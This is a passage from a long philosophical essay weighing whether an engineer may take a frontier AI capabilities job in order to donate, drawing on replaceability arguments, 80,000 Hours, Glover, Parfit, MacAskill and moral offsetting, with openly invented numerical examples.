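Turning down the AI company also has knock-on effects. If she goes to the trading firm, she may take a place from another machine learning engineer, who then accepts the job at the AI company. Her choice would then take less talent away from AI than it appears to. Nobody can trace such a chain very far, but the next step or two are sometimes predictable, especially in a small field where people know who else has applied.

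### 80,000 Hours' retreat from the argument

80,000 Hours had made replaceability one of its central ideas, but backed away from it in 2015. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* says people were misusing the argument in two ways. Some dismissed the harm done by a job they wanted to take, and others dismissed the good they could do at an effective nonprofit. Both groups assumed that a replacement would do nearly everything they would have done. The article points out that even half the harm done by a very harmful job is still a lot.

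It gives several reasons to expect replacement to be incomplete. The employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is the top candidate and may be much better than the next one. The displaced candidate also does other work instead, and its effects are hard to trace.

In the article, 80,000 Hours apologises for sometimes giving a misleadingly simple picture, in which a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Todd had told Kuhn's readers that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that people in harmful careers have no net direct impact, but the organisation now concedes that it had at least come close to claiming this.

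Much of the case for earning to give still holds, since a replacement would be very unlikely to make the same donations. But the article calls replaceability a relatively weak argument for earning to give. It puts more weight on the flexibility of money and on some people being unusually good at earning it.

80,000 Hours' later guide to frontier AI companies makes similar points about jobs there. A job offer suggests that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that talent is a bottleneck, so more work should get done if more people are willing to work for these companies.

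I find the first point stronger for some jobs than for others.

Two applicants for an ordinary engineering post may be so close in ability that interviewers can barely tell them apart. But if a star researcher accounts for two days of progress a year, the next-best candidate may account for only a few hours.

High pay is harder to interpret. A company may pay a lot because good engineers are scarce, in which case it may struggle to replace one who turns down the job. Or it may be bidding for people who already work for its competitors, in which case each hire mostly moves talent around the industry. The guide's remarks on pay and hiring also date from August 2024, before AI agents took over much of the coding at some of these companies.

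80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. That doesn't justify treating the worker as irreplaceable. As the commenter who disagreed with Kuhn about hiring standards argued, uncertainty about the labour market is a reason to fall back on the simple economic estimate, which lies between no extra work and a full extra job. The engineer can improve on that estimate by asking the company what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as the 2015 article recommends. She could also ask how long the post has been open and whether the team has a fixed number of places.

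### When the replacement could be an AI agent

If AI agents can do the engineer's work, the company could run more agents instead of hiring someone else. Her refusal would then make little difference to progress, provided the company had enough chips to run them.

The formula would miss this because it counts jobs, not the work done. Suppose agents could do everything she does at a fixed cost. If engineers became slightly cheaper than agents, the company would hire many more of them, so demand for engineers would be very elastic and the formula would give a figure close to 1. But the new engineers would take over work from agents, so total research might hardly increase. In its 2014 analysis, 80,000 Hours warned that an industry's output matters more than the number of people it employs, and agents make that warning more important.

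But AI agents can also make an engineer harder to replace, because a small difference in judgement between two candidates affects the work of every agent they direct. Engineers who mostly write routine code are probably becoming easier to replace, while those who can choose good experiments and notice when agents have gone wrong may be becoming harder to replace. Our engineer would need to know which kind of work the company mostly wants her for.

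### Doing a harm that would happen anyway

Even if exactly the same harm would happen whether or not she took the job, it is unclear whether that would excuse her for doing it.

MacAskill compares Sophie's position with Jim's in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captain is about to have 20 captives shot. He offers to free 19 of them if Jim, a visitor, shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, all 20 die. The captive he shoots would have died anyway, so Jim makes nobody worse off and saves 19 people. Williams used the case to criticise utilitarianism, but supposed that the utilitarian "is probably right in this case". MacAskill reads Williams as objecting that utilitarianism makes the answer too obvious and can't explain why Jim should feel torn.

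80,000 Hours' 2015 article gives a case that points the other way. If a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first, even though the victim would have died anyway. The obvious difference from Jim's case is that this shooter saves nobody. So suppose someone pays him, and he donates enough of the money to save 19 people elsewhere, as many as Jim saves. Many people would still think he acts wrongly, even though he, like Jim, makes nobody worse off.

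MacAskill could reply that the shooter intends to kill, whereas Sophie doesn't intend to harm the climate. But Jim also intends to kill, and MacAskill thinks he should. A better explanation may be that all 20 captives have reason to want Jim to accept. If they don't know whom he will shoot, each has a 19 in 20 chance of surviving instead of none, but the shooter's victim gains nothing from the donations.

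This gives our engineer a reason to care about where her money goes. If it reduces the risk from AI, the people her work endangers also stand to benefit, as the captives do, whereas most of them wouldn't benefit from malaria nets. Wherever she gives, the comparison with Jim depends on the assumption that someone else would otherwise do all of her work. If her taking the job adds half a job's worth of work to the total, much of the harm she does would not have happened without her, and she needs a different justification for that part.

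Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics that contains support for both sides. In one example, four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners. I could be one of them, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth person would take my place with the miners. If I count my share of the joint rescue, I save 25 people by joining it and only ten by going elsewhere. But if I go elsewhere, all 110 people survive. Parfit concludes that I should consider the difference I make, not my share, and the replaceability argument rests on the same principle.

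In another of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. For our engineer, the set might include everyone willing to take the job, since the job would stay unfilled if they all refused.

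Kagan doubts this kind of solution because, although a group may have a duty to act differently, it isn't clear whether each member inherits that duty or what she should do if it conflicts with her own. He would rather show that each person's act does make a difference, at least in expectation. His approach doesn't excuse the engineer when replacement is partial. But if replacement really were complete, she would do no harm on his view, apart from side effects.

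### Small contributions and side effects

Glover separates the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that the difference is too small to matter. He argues against the second with a story in which 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. They later feel guilty, so on their next raid each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates, telling himself that nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which comes to one lunch.

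An engineer who brings powerful AI forward by 90 minutes for each year she works is in a similar position. Nobody would notice 90 minutes, but 6,000 people doing the same would bring it forward by about a year for every year they work. So it is a poor excuse that her own contribution is small. But it does matter whether someone would replace her, just as a bandit who stays at home saves 100 beans only if nobody joins the raid in his place.

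Glover finds the argument from replacement much harder to dismiss, at least for people who judge acts by their consequences. He notes that it would also excuse a hired killer or a guard at Bergen-Belsen, since someone could always be found for those jobs. His main answer is that the weapons scientist considers too few consequences. A scientist who refuses the job can look for useful research, whereas a rival who fails to get it might not care whether his next project is useful. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower his colleagues' opinion of weapons research, and it lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

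Our engineer's refusal might have similar effects, though they would vary with her reputation. Many people might hear of it if a famous researcher turned down a frontier company and said why, but hardly anyone would notice if a recent graduate did. Glover accepts that side effects won't always be a strong enough reason to refuse. He says they might not be for a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work.

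The objection that this reasoning would excuse even a hit man also comes up in the Oxford Uehiro Centre article on Wall Street. In a comment below it, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that replaceability can't justify jobs that involve gross violations of people's rights, such as the hit man's, but may help justify jobs that do harm only indirectly and in certain circumstances. The article's author replied with the example of ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison too weak to kill alone, arguing that what they do is still reprehensible even though each contributes only part of the killing.

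Chappell's proposal seems right, but it is hard to apply to capabilities work. Training a model doesn't obviously violate anyone's rights, but exposing everyone to a serious risk of death without their consent might. Someone who thinks it does can rely much less on replaceability to justify the work, however easily the employer could hire someone else.

### When a replacement would harm different people

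The argument that nobody is worse off also requires the replacement to harm the same people. CO2 spreads around the world, so MacAskill can treat Sophie and her replacement as harming the same people. He accepts that this doesn't hold for a trader who speculates on wheat. She would trade different commodities at different times from her replacement, so she would harm some people who would otherwise have been fine.

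If she does less harm in total than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. She changes who gets hurt but reduces the harm, and he thinks this gives her a reason to take the job even if it pays no better than a harmless one. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, he compares her to a bomber who destroys an arms factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die. In that case the good she does must be much greater than the harm, just as saving 101 civilians would not justify the bomber in killing 100.

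A catastrophe that killed everyone would have the same victims whichever engineer had helped to cause it, so in that respect her case resembles Sophie's. Smaller harms can have different victims depending on who does the job. If she builds a feature that criminals use for fraud, its victims may be people who would have kept their money if the next candidate had been hired instead.

### If every candidate reasons this way

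Suppose only two people have a skill that an AI company needs for its next model, and both think the project is dangerous. Each is willing to take the job because they assume the other would take it anyway. Both are right, and the company gets its model. If both had refused, the project would have stalled.

In *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, Portmore discusses cases with this structure, in which one person's act would do good only if a second person also acted. The natural remedy is for the two to talk and agree to refuse. That could work for a handful of leading researchers, but it would achieve little for an ordinary engineering job with hundreds of qualified applicants, most of whom see nothing wrong with the work.

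Glover doesn't think it helps to respond to this reasoning, as people often do, by asking "what if everyone did that?" He reports an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If everyone developed chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But the scientist proposes only to take such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. If everyone did only that, the amount of weapons research would stay the same. Once the description includes all the relevant facts, asking what would happen if everyone did it leads to the same answer as asking what difference one person makes.

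If more of a company's applicants reasoned this way, however, our engineer's giving would become more replaceable, along with her work. The case for taking a harmful job to donate depends on the next candidate keeping the money. Suppose he would instead give $300,000 a year to recipients that are just as good. With full replacement, and ignoring what he would give from another job, her $450,000 a year in donations adds only $150,000.

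Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people who do something influences others, whose behaviour then influences still more people. A few refusals could make capabilities work less respectable and lead more people to refuse. If many people who worry about AI take the jobs anyway, newcomers may conclude that the worry can't be very serious.

People may also misuse the argument. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, explains that even if it were fine to do apparently wrong things that make no difference, widespread belief in this could have terrible results, because people would use it to rationalise whatever they wanted to do. One response is to keep the principle secret, which is called esoteric morality. 80,000 Hours never went that far, but after seeing people misapply replaceability for several years, it wrote that not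 drawing attention to the idea might have been better.

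## Weighing the harm against the donations

If replacement is only partial, our engineer does some harm that would not have happened without her, and her donations have to make up for it. To compare the two, she has to measure them in the same unit. 80,000 Hours has published such a calculation for finance, where both are easier to estimate than in AI.

### The estimate for finance

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* uses the example of a person who earns $200,000 a year in finance and donates $50,000. The figures are old, and the charity estimates behind them date from 2016.

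80,000 Hours measures good in units, each equal to the good done by giving $1 to a random American. GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, serves people about 100 times poorer, and a dollar does more for someone who has less. 80,000 Hours counts a dollar to GiveDirectly as 20 units instead of 100, in case making rich countries richer has wider benefits. It judges the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, to be about four times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, so a dollar there is worth 80 units. Spending $50,000 on nets saves about seven lives a year and, on these figures, does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans.

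80,000 Hours found a rough estimate that people in finance cost the rest of the American economy about 30% of their salary. It puts this at about $70,000 a year, though 30% of a $200,000 salary is $60,000. It also made its own estimate that jobs that make a financial crisis more likely do $42,000 of harm a year. By these estimates, the benefits are between 57 and 95 times the harm.

Almost all of that gap comes from the factor of 80. If the person gave to a charity that did no more good per dollar than handing cash to random Americans, the donations would roughly cancel the harm. If they gave to GiveDirectly instead of funding bed nets, the benefits would be 14 to 24 times the harm.

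It also matters who bears the harm. The estimate assumes the losses fall on Americans of ordinary income. If a wheat speculator took the same $42,000 to $70,000 from people as poor as GiveDirectly's recipients, each dollar of harm would also count 20 times, and the benefits would be only three to five times as large as the harm. If a trader wins money from rich investors, each dollar they lose counts for less. 80,000 Hours' *Is wealth inequality so extreme that it’s OK to be a ruthless* (2015) accepts that parts of quantitative finance are a socially useless contest over who gets some income, but argues that global inequality weakens this objection. Moving money from a wealthy investor to a poor family can do a lot of good even if the trading creates nothing.

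The estimate of harm is uncertain, though probably not wrong by a factor of 50. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, cite a calculation that people in finance earn 1.4% of GDP through rent-seeking, which means gaining income at other people's expense without creating anything. They put the sector's share of all income at 4.3%, so rent-seeking would account for about a third of what people in finance earn. This is close to 30%, but they call the estimates they use for various professions highly uncertain.

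80,000 Hours' *Show me the harm* (2013) instead estimated how harmful finance would have to be to outweigh the donations. The average employee of the investment bank Goldman Sachs earned about $500,000, and donating half of that could save about 100 lives a year. (This implies $2,500 per life, against about $7,000 in the later estimate.) To outweigh this, each employee would have to cause about 100 deaths a year, and all 32,000 employees would have to cause 3.2 million, around 5% of the world's annual deaths. For the rest of finance to be equally harmful, it would have to do as much damage as all the deaths in the world.

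These figures are for the average employee. 80,000 Hours says in a note that the last bankers hired might do more harm than average, if finance is useful up to a certain size and harmful beyond it. But they would have to be far more harmful to change the answer.

### A criticism from Oxford

The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* argues that calculations like these can mislead the person making them. It criticizes the case for Wall Street jobs that MacAskill made in Quartz's *To save the world, don’t get a job at a charity*. A donor can easily work out how many lives her gifts save but can hardly estimate how many people her trading hurts. She also feels wholly responsible for the good but shares responsibility for the harm with thousands of colleagues, so the harm weighs on her less. The article mentions food speculation and bets against a country's currency as ways to cause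 harm that wouldn't appear in a donor's accounts.

The article also quotes Brooke Allen, who claims more than three decades of experience on Wall Street. Allen asked how much everyone in the business of turning mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and the answer was "More than they have ever made."

MacAskill did not reply in the comments, but he had already addressed the objection. In *Doing Harm Through Law?*, MacAskill (2013) called it implausible that a corporate lawyer who gives away a large part of her income does more harm than good. He gave no figures, but *Show me the harm*, published a month later, estimated that 30% to 75% of all pay in American finance would be enough to lift everyone in the world above the poverty line of $1.25 a day. By comparison, the harshest critics of finance blamed the financial crisis for hundreds of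 thousands of deaths and about 100 million more people in poverty.

For finance as a whole, then, 80,000 Hours had the stronger argument, provided the money goes to very good charities. But Allen was talking about a particularly harmful part of finance, and MacAskill later made some concessions about that part. The article on harmful jobs that he co-wrote says many of the bank executives who oversaw poor lending before the crisis plausibly did more harm than they could have offset by donating their whole income.

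The critic's point about counting is harder to answer. One commenter objected that a banker would have to cause tens or hundreds of deaths for the harm to match the donations, and the critic replied that this was only a possibility. Most people will find that possibility remote in finance. But *Show me the harm* relies on the required harm being absurdly large, and our engineer fears that AI could kill everyone.

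### An invented AI case

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5,000 people contribute equally to progress at the frontier of AI, and 1% more people would produce 0.3% more progress (an elasticity of 0.3). A worker takes a job at a frontier AI company and donates $300,000 a year to AI safety.

She adds 0.02% to the number of people, which raises the rate of progress by 0.006%. Each year she works therefore brings powerful AI forward by 0.006% of a year, or about 32 minutes.

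To compare 32 minutes with $300,000, she needs a dollar value for a year's delay, meaning the amount of extra safety donations that would reduce the risk of a catastrophe as much as the delay would. If that value is $5 billion, 32 minutes is worth about $300,000 (0.006% of $5 billion). If a year's delay is worth more than that, the job does more harm than the gift does good.

In general, the price at which the harm equals the gift is:

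donation × contributors ÷ (elasticity × share of her work that would not otherwise happen)

If half the work would be done anyway, by the reasoning in the previous section, the price doubles to $10 billion. Other changes to the inputs affect it much more.

| Change to the example | A year's delay must be worth less than |
|---|---|
| None | $5 billion |
| Half the work would be done anyway | $10 billion |
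| Elasticity of 0.05, because chips limit progress | $30 billion |
| Elasticity of 1 | $1.5 billion |
| She contributes as much as 50 average people | $100 million |
| She donates $3 million a year | $50 billion |
| A harmless job would let her donate $200,000 | $1.7 billion |

An employer that matched her donations would raise the figure in the same proportion. A brilliant researcher's donations, however, would have to grow as fast as her contribution. A company may pay its best people 50 times the average, but they would have to give almost all of it away.

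In the last row, only the extra $100,000 counts in favour of the AI job. The same applies to our engineer, who speeds up AI by 50 minutes a year if her joining adds half a job. Her $450,000 in donations outweighs that harm as long as a year's delay is worth less than about $4.7 billion. But she could give $350,000 from the trading firm, so she has to believe a year's delay is worth less than about $1.1 billion to prefer the AI company.

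### The price of a year

Nobody has measured what a year's delay is worth. Suppose two people agree that a year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. One of them thinks another $1 billion for safety research would lower the chance by half a point, so a year's delay is worth $2 billion to her. The other thinks $1 billion would lower it by only a twentieth of a point, so a year's delay is worth $20 billion to him. In the invented example, she should take the job and he should not, although they agree about everything else.

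It is hard to see how either of them could prove the other wrong. Researchers can compare deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but they can't compare worlds with and without a safety research programme, and the catastrophe in question has never happened. People also disagree about whether a delay would help, and someone worried about a hardware overhang might think it has no value or does harm. The value of a delay probably also rises as AI gets closer to critical levels of capability.

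The question may be easier to think about in hours. A price of $5 billion for a year of delay is about $570,000 an hour. The worker could ask several safety researchers whether they would prefer another $570,000 for their field or another hour before powerful AI arrives. Their answers would only be opinions, but if they all strongly preferred the same option, she would have some guidance.

If she gives to AI safety, her work and her gifts both change the chance of the same catastrophe, so she can compare them without knowing how bad it would be.

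This is no longer true if she gives to another cause. Suppose again that a year's delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. A year's delay would then prevent 80 million deaths on average, so the 32 minutes she takes away each year would cause 4,800. Her $300,000 would save about 43 lives if spent on bed nets, at $7,000 per life. The nets would save more lives than her work takes only if a year's delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than about a hundredth of a percentage point. So someone who takes the risk seriously can hardly justify capabilities work by giving to malaria charities.

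### When the good outweighs the harm but the job may still be wrong

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to harmful jobs is that it may be wrong to cause harm even for the sake of a much greater good. His example is Transplant, in which a surgeon kills one person and uses her organs to save five others.

He replies with two cases he also uses for the wheat speculator: diverting a train (Trolley) and bombing an arms factory (Tactical Bombing). Most people accept diverting the train, and many accept the bombing. The deaths in both cases are a side effect, whereas the surgeon intends to kill.

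MacAskill applies this to a lawyer for a drug company who helps suppress cheap copies of its medicines and gives away her earnings. Poor patients suffer, but she does not intend that. If she can persuade the company to drop its most damaging legal cases, perhaps by warning about bad publicity, she does less harm than her replacement would, and her situation resembles Trolley; otherwise it resembles Tactical Bombing.

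MacAskill argues that someone earning to give does not intend the harm because she would choose a harmless job if it paid as well. This test is too easy to pass, since a hit man who only wants money would also prefer to earn it without killing anyone, and MacAskill does not want to excuse him. A better test is whether the plan would still work if the harm did not occur. The hit man does not get paid if the victim survives, whereas a wheat speculator would still make her profit if her trades did not affect the poor. The drug company's lawyer is a harder case, because the company pays her to keep cheap medicine off the market, and it is difficult to separate that from the harm to patients who cannot afford the expensive kind.

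By this test, the catastrophe our engineer fears is a side effect, because she would still get paid and could still donate if the models she helps to build turned out to be safe. But the company pays her to make AI more capable, so faster progress is part of her plan. In this respect she is like the bomber, who intends to destroy the factory but would be glad if everyone nearby survived.

Some people might say that speeding up AI in itself wrongs others, because it takes away time they need to protect themselves. The harm would then be much closer to what the company pays an employee to do. This seems right if she helps the company rush past a safety test, since the company gains from what puts people in danger. For ordinary capabilities work, it is more natural to treat the lost time as a cause of the risk, and the risk as a side effect of the work.

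That does not make the work permissible. 80,000 Hours says it can be right to tolerate civilian deaths in a just war if those who fight it make an effort to avoid them. The bomber has no other way to destroy the factory, but the engineer could avoid the harm her job may cause by accepting an offer from a trading firm, which would let her give almost as much.

Some philosophers would reject the whole comparison. McMahan's *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* quotes Amia Srinivasan, who holds that people shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects outweigh the bad, because what they do with their own lives matters morally. Her objection applies whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

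### Schindler

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis that made mess kits and later ammunition. Schindler used his earnings to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. People admire him for this, and MacAskill thinks they still would if he could instead have escaped and saved far fewer people without working for the Nazis. MacAskill concludes that working for an immoral organisation is not always immoral. He challenges anyone who objects to jobs because they cause harm to explain why Schindler acted well.

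The example refutes a blanket rule against such work, but Schindler differs from our engineer in ways that could explain why he acted well and she might not. He sabotaged production, whereas she would have to do her job well to keep her salary. He also knew whom he was saving and could see whether it worked, while she relies on a series of guesses about research projects. And he acted in an emergency, when no ordinary job would have saved nearly as many people. 80,000 Hours uses him for the opposite purpose, as an extreme example of the exceptional circumstances in which it might be right to take a seriously harmful job.

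### A test with numbers in it

80,000 Hours offers a procedure for deciding whether such a job is permissible:

1. If the total benefits, after subtracting any hidden harms, are smaller than the harms, don't take it.
2. If the benefits are at least 100 times the harms, and you are highly confident of this, they plausibly outweigh any moral rule against the job.
3. If the ratio is between 1 and 100, ask whether you would harm people as a means to your end, whether the people made worse off do not consent, whether anyone exploits them, and whether the arrangement is unjust. If any answer is yes, it is probably best not to take the job.

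The threshold of 100 could be 10 for people with more consequentialist views and 1,000 or more for people who give more weight to rules and rights. If the harm is only a side effect, a ratio between 2 and 5 may be enough, and consent also lowers the threshold.

The finance example's ratio of 57 to 95 is just short of 100, so the details of the job matter. In 80,000 Hours' view, a hedge fund trader who profits at the expense of other investors passes because those investors know the risks of trading, much as friends who play poker accept that they may lose. An asset manager who doesn't beat the market wastes his clients' money, but he can take the job and donate if he doesn't deceive them. The test rules out someone who sold mortgages before the financial crisis by hiding the risks from borrowers.

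The test is much harder to pass for the worker in the AI example. For her gifts to do 100 times as much good as her work does harm, a year's delay would have to be worth less than $50 million, or about $5,700 an hour. Hardly anyone who gives money to reduce AI risk could believe in a value that low. The limit rises to $500 million at a ratio of 10, $1 billion at a ratio of 5, and $2.5 billion at a ratio of 2.

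She then has to answer the questions in the third step. The most awkward is about consent, because nobody asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk. She could reply that her donations make the same people safer on balance, so nobody ends up worse off. That reply depends on whether she may count her work and her donations as a single act, a question that also arises when people try to offset a harm they have done.

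The ratios have a weak basis. 80,000 Hours calls them its "rough impression of the literature" and cites no survey or particular works for them. It says most ethicists would accept killing one person to save 100,000, which shows that a limit exists but not that it is near 100. The example is also about killing, and it isn't clear that the same ratio applies to a job that costs many strangers a few dollars each. It also isn't obvious why a consequentialist would want a ratio of 10, since in principle anything above 1 is enough. The extra margin makes sense as protection against errors and overlooked harms, but then it should depend on how uncertain the estimates are. The figures assume certainty about the size of the harms and benefits, and 80,000 Hours says real cases call for significantly more caution.

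Replaceability makes the ratio even less reliable. If the harm is only what the worker adds beyond what her replacement would do, a nearly perfect replacement reduces it almost to zero, and the ratio becomes enormous. A hit man who does hardly more harm than the next candidate would could then pass the second step with a small donation. To avoid this, one would have to count the harm the worker does directly when asking whether she breaks a moral rule, and the harm she adds when asking whether she does net good. 80,000 Hours specifies that the benefits in the second step are counterfactual but does not say the same of the harms.

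### Reasons for caution that consequentialists can accept

Someone who cares only about results still has reason to distrust a calculation that favours a harmful job, because it may leave things out. If people think a job is harmful, even wrongly, the reputations of the worker and the causes she supports can suffer. 80,000 Hours says the effective altruism community's association with finance has already put some people off. The worker may also lose her motivation, or her industry may shrink. Earnings in investment banking fell significantly after the financial crisis led to new rules, and laws to slow AI development could also reduce pay at frontier AI companies.

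Some of the indirect effects are good. *Show me the harm* argued that taking a job in finance sends a weak signal, since many people do it for the money, while giving away half of one's income is unusual and may inspire others. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that someone inside a harmful company can expose it. Its example was Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, who sent her chief executive a seven-page email about an "elaborate accounting hoax" in August 2001. By her account, the company confiscated her hard drive and moved her desk. Enron went bankrupt four months after the email. An engineer who sees her employer hide a dangerous test result could do something similar, but the chance of that is hard to estimate, and she could lose the job that funds her donations.

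The benefits are also likely to be smaller than she thinks. If she compares 20 safety projects and funds the one that looks best, it probably looks best partly because she has overestimated it (regression to the mean). People are also prone to deceive themselves when they stand to gain. Our engineer would live on $150,000 in any of the three jobs, so money would not tempt her much, but the AI company may offer her more influence or status. 80,000 Hours adds that people who thought they were doing harm for the greater good have a terrible record.

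A different reason comes from moral uncertainty. Suppose our engineer is fairly sure that only consequences matter, and that by this standard the AI job is slightly better than the trading job. If there is still some chance that the AI job is seriously wrong, it may be wiser to take the trading job. Other people's moral views also matter practically, because people who think her job is wrong may refuse to work with her later.

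The moral risk is easiest to avoid when a harmless job is nearly as good. 80,000 Hours guesses that such jobs usually exist. In finance, for example, venture capital pays very well and seems neutral or beneficial. The same argument favours the trading firm for our engineer, so long as its profits don't fund AI development. It doesn't help someone whose skills are worth several times as much to an AI company as to any other employer.

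### What the FTX fraud does and doesn't show

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX with the stated goal of earning to give. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars in customer money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. 80,000 Hours had featured him on its page about earning to give, and says it is now ashamed of having promoted him.

The case illustrates several of the reasons for caution. Depositors lost their savings. The scandal may also have damaged the causes he supported and the idea of earning to give, and no estimate of his future donations would have included that harm. Those donations turned out to be worth far less than they had seemed, because much of the fortune was never his. Courts can also order charities to return money that came from fraud, so a charity may lose a gift after relying on it to hire people. He could instead have run an honest exchange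 and given away less.

But fraud differs from a lawful harmful job in ways that limit the comparison. A fraudster gets the money he gives away by deceiving people, so harming them is his means of getting it, and they have not consented. That makes fraud closer to Transplant than to Tactical Bombing. Fraud also depends on secrecy and tends to collapse when someone discovers it, whereas our engineer's work is legal and her employer advertises it. Replaceability matters less for fraud too, since another founder in Bankman-Fried's place might well have left the customers' money alone.

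People who defend harmful jobs can therefore condemn him without giving up their position, and 80,000 Hours itself says he was wrong "on any view". The case is more useful as a warning about conduct within a job. Running an exchange is not obviously harmful, and someone who applied the test before taking the job could easily have approved it. 80,000 Hours recommends judging specific actions as well as jobs, and rules out covering up unethical behaviour even by people who do important work. An engineer who had decided that capabilities work was permissible would still have to refuse if her manager asked her to conceal safety test results.

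## Moral offsetting

An engineer who works at a frontier AI company and gives to AI safety may argue that her donations protect the same people her job endangers. If the donations reduce the risk at least as much as the job raises it, she may feel that nobody has a complaint against her. She is relying on moral offsetting, the hope that her donations cancel the wrongness of the harm her job does.

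In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster (2019) describes Jeff, a vegetarian who works out that a year of eating meat would harm animals about as much as giving an extra $200 to animal welfare charities would help them. He would much rather do both than neither, so he eats meat and donates the $200. He might hope that the donation cancels the wrongness of eating meat, so that doing both is permissible even though eating meat alone is not. Or he might hope only that it cancels the blame, so that he is no worse a person overall, even if he still does something wrong.

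### Preventing, compensating and outweighing

Offsetting is easy to confuse with other ways of dealing with a harm. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine that Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches the brick before it lands, he prevents the harm. If it breaks a bone and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her, though he has still wronged her. He could also donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which would spare other people a similar injury, or to UNICEF, which would help people with other problems. John and colleagues call all of these offsets, but the two donations are the puzzling ones, because Gemma gets nothing from them.

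Saying that a good outweighs a harm means only that there is more good than harm in total, whoever gets it. In one of Foerster's examples, a man is blocking the only path to five people in danger, and a rescuer has to step on his foot to reach them. Saving five lives outweighs a sore foot, but Foerster doesn't count this as offsetting, because the rescuer can't do the good act without the harmful one. Jeff, by contrast, could give his $200 and stay vegetarian.

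On this definition, our engineer's $450,000 a year has two parts. She could give $350,000 from the trading firm, so that part is like Jeff's $200. The other $100,000 depends on the AI job, so it is more like the rescue. John and colleagues mention this kind of case in a footnote, where someone flies to a business meeting and earns a great deal from the trip. They doubt that using the earnings to make up for the flight is offsetting, and would call it choosing the lesser evil.

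So if she defends the job by citing only what she couldn't do without it, she again has to weigh the harm against an extra $100,000. Offsetting is a more ambitious defence, in which she counts the whole $450,000 on the ground that the people she endangers get their safety back.

### How carbon offsets are supposed to work

Moral offsetting is modelled on carbon offsetting, as when an airline passenger pays for enough new trees to absorb the carbon from her flight. John and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that people who successfully offset all their emissions "do no harm by emissions" and therefore do no injustice by them. MacAskill relies on the same idea in a footnote to his defence of Sophie's petrochemical job. He writes that if people offset more than they emit, they make some people better off and nobody worse off.

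Because the weather is chaotic, a flight over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo Basin in June set off separate chains of changes that don't cancel out. Decades later, storms will form at different times and places than they otherwise would have, killing some people who would have lived and sparing others who would have died. John and colleagues conclude that the passenger hasn't caught the brick. She has harmed some people and helped others, much like Hiroki when he gives to the bricklayers' charity.

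Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, nevertheless defend offsets that remove greenhouse gases from the air. In their reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they explain why with a lottery. Someone is about to draw a ball from a bag to decide which of a hundred people will suffer a harm, and you shake the bag. You have almost certainly changed who will suffer, but each person still has a 1 in 100 chance, so you have imposed no risk on anyone. If the passenger buys enough offsets at the right times, she too changes who is harmed without raising any particular person's risk.

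In one example, two boaters' engines leak a toxin into a river that people downstream drink from. Meg runs a machine that removes the same amount of toxin from that river, so no one's risk changes. Greg runs his machine in a different river, which makes one town safer but leaves the town downstream of his boat in more danger. It isn't clear how he could justify that to the people there.

### Safety donations and the same risk

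Donations to AI safety look more like Meg's machine than Greg's, because research that made human extinction less likely would protect every person on Earth.

Suppose each year of the engineer's job adds 2 in a billion to everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and each year's donations remove 5 in a billion. Everyone ends up 3 in a billion safer. With eight billion people in the world, her work causes 16 deaths on average and her donations prevent 40. (The numbers are invented, and 2 in a billion may be much too small. If a year's delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the 50 minutes she takes away each year would add about 950 in a billion. The argument depends only on how the two numbers compare.)

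If she bought malaria nets instead, her $450,000 would save about 64 lives at $7,000 each. That is more than 40, so with these numbers the nets do more good in total. But a teacher in Osaka would face an extra 2-in-a-billion risk and get nothing in return, while the people who slept under the nets would be protected from a different danger. The nets might outweigh the harm, but they wouldn't offset it the way Meg offsets hers.

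Offsetting is in one respect easier to defend for AI risk than for carbon. Someone who takes a flight and plants trees to offset it will almost certainly cause some people to die who would otherwise have lived, whereas the engineer's work and donations will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. If her work did cause one, everyone would lose, and if her donations prevented one, everyone would gain. She is therefore unlikely to kill some people and save others through her effect on this risk. The argument doesn't cover smaller harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, because safety research may not help their victims.

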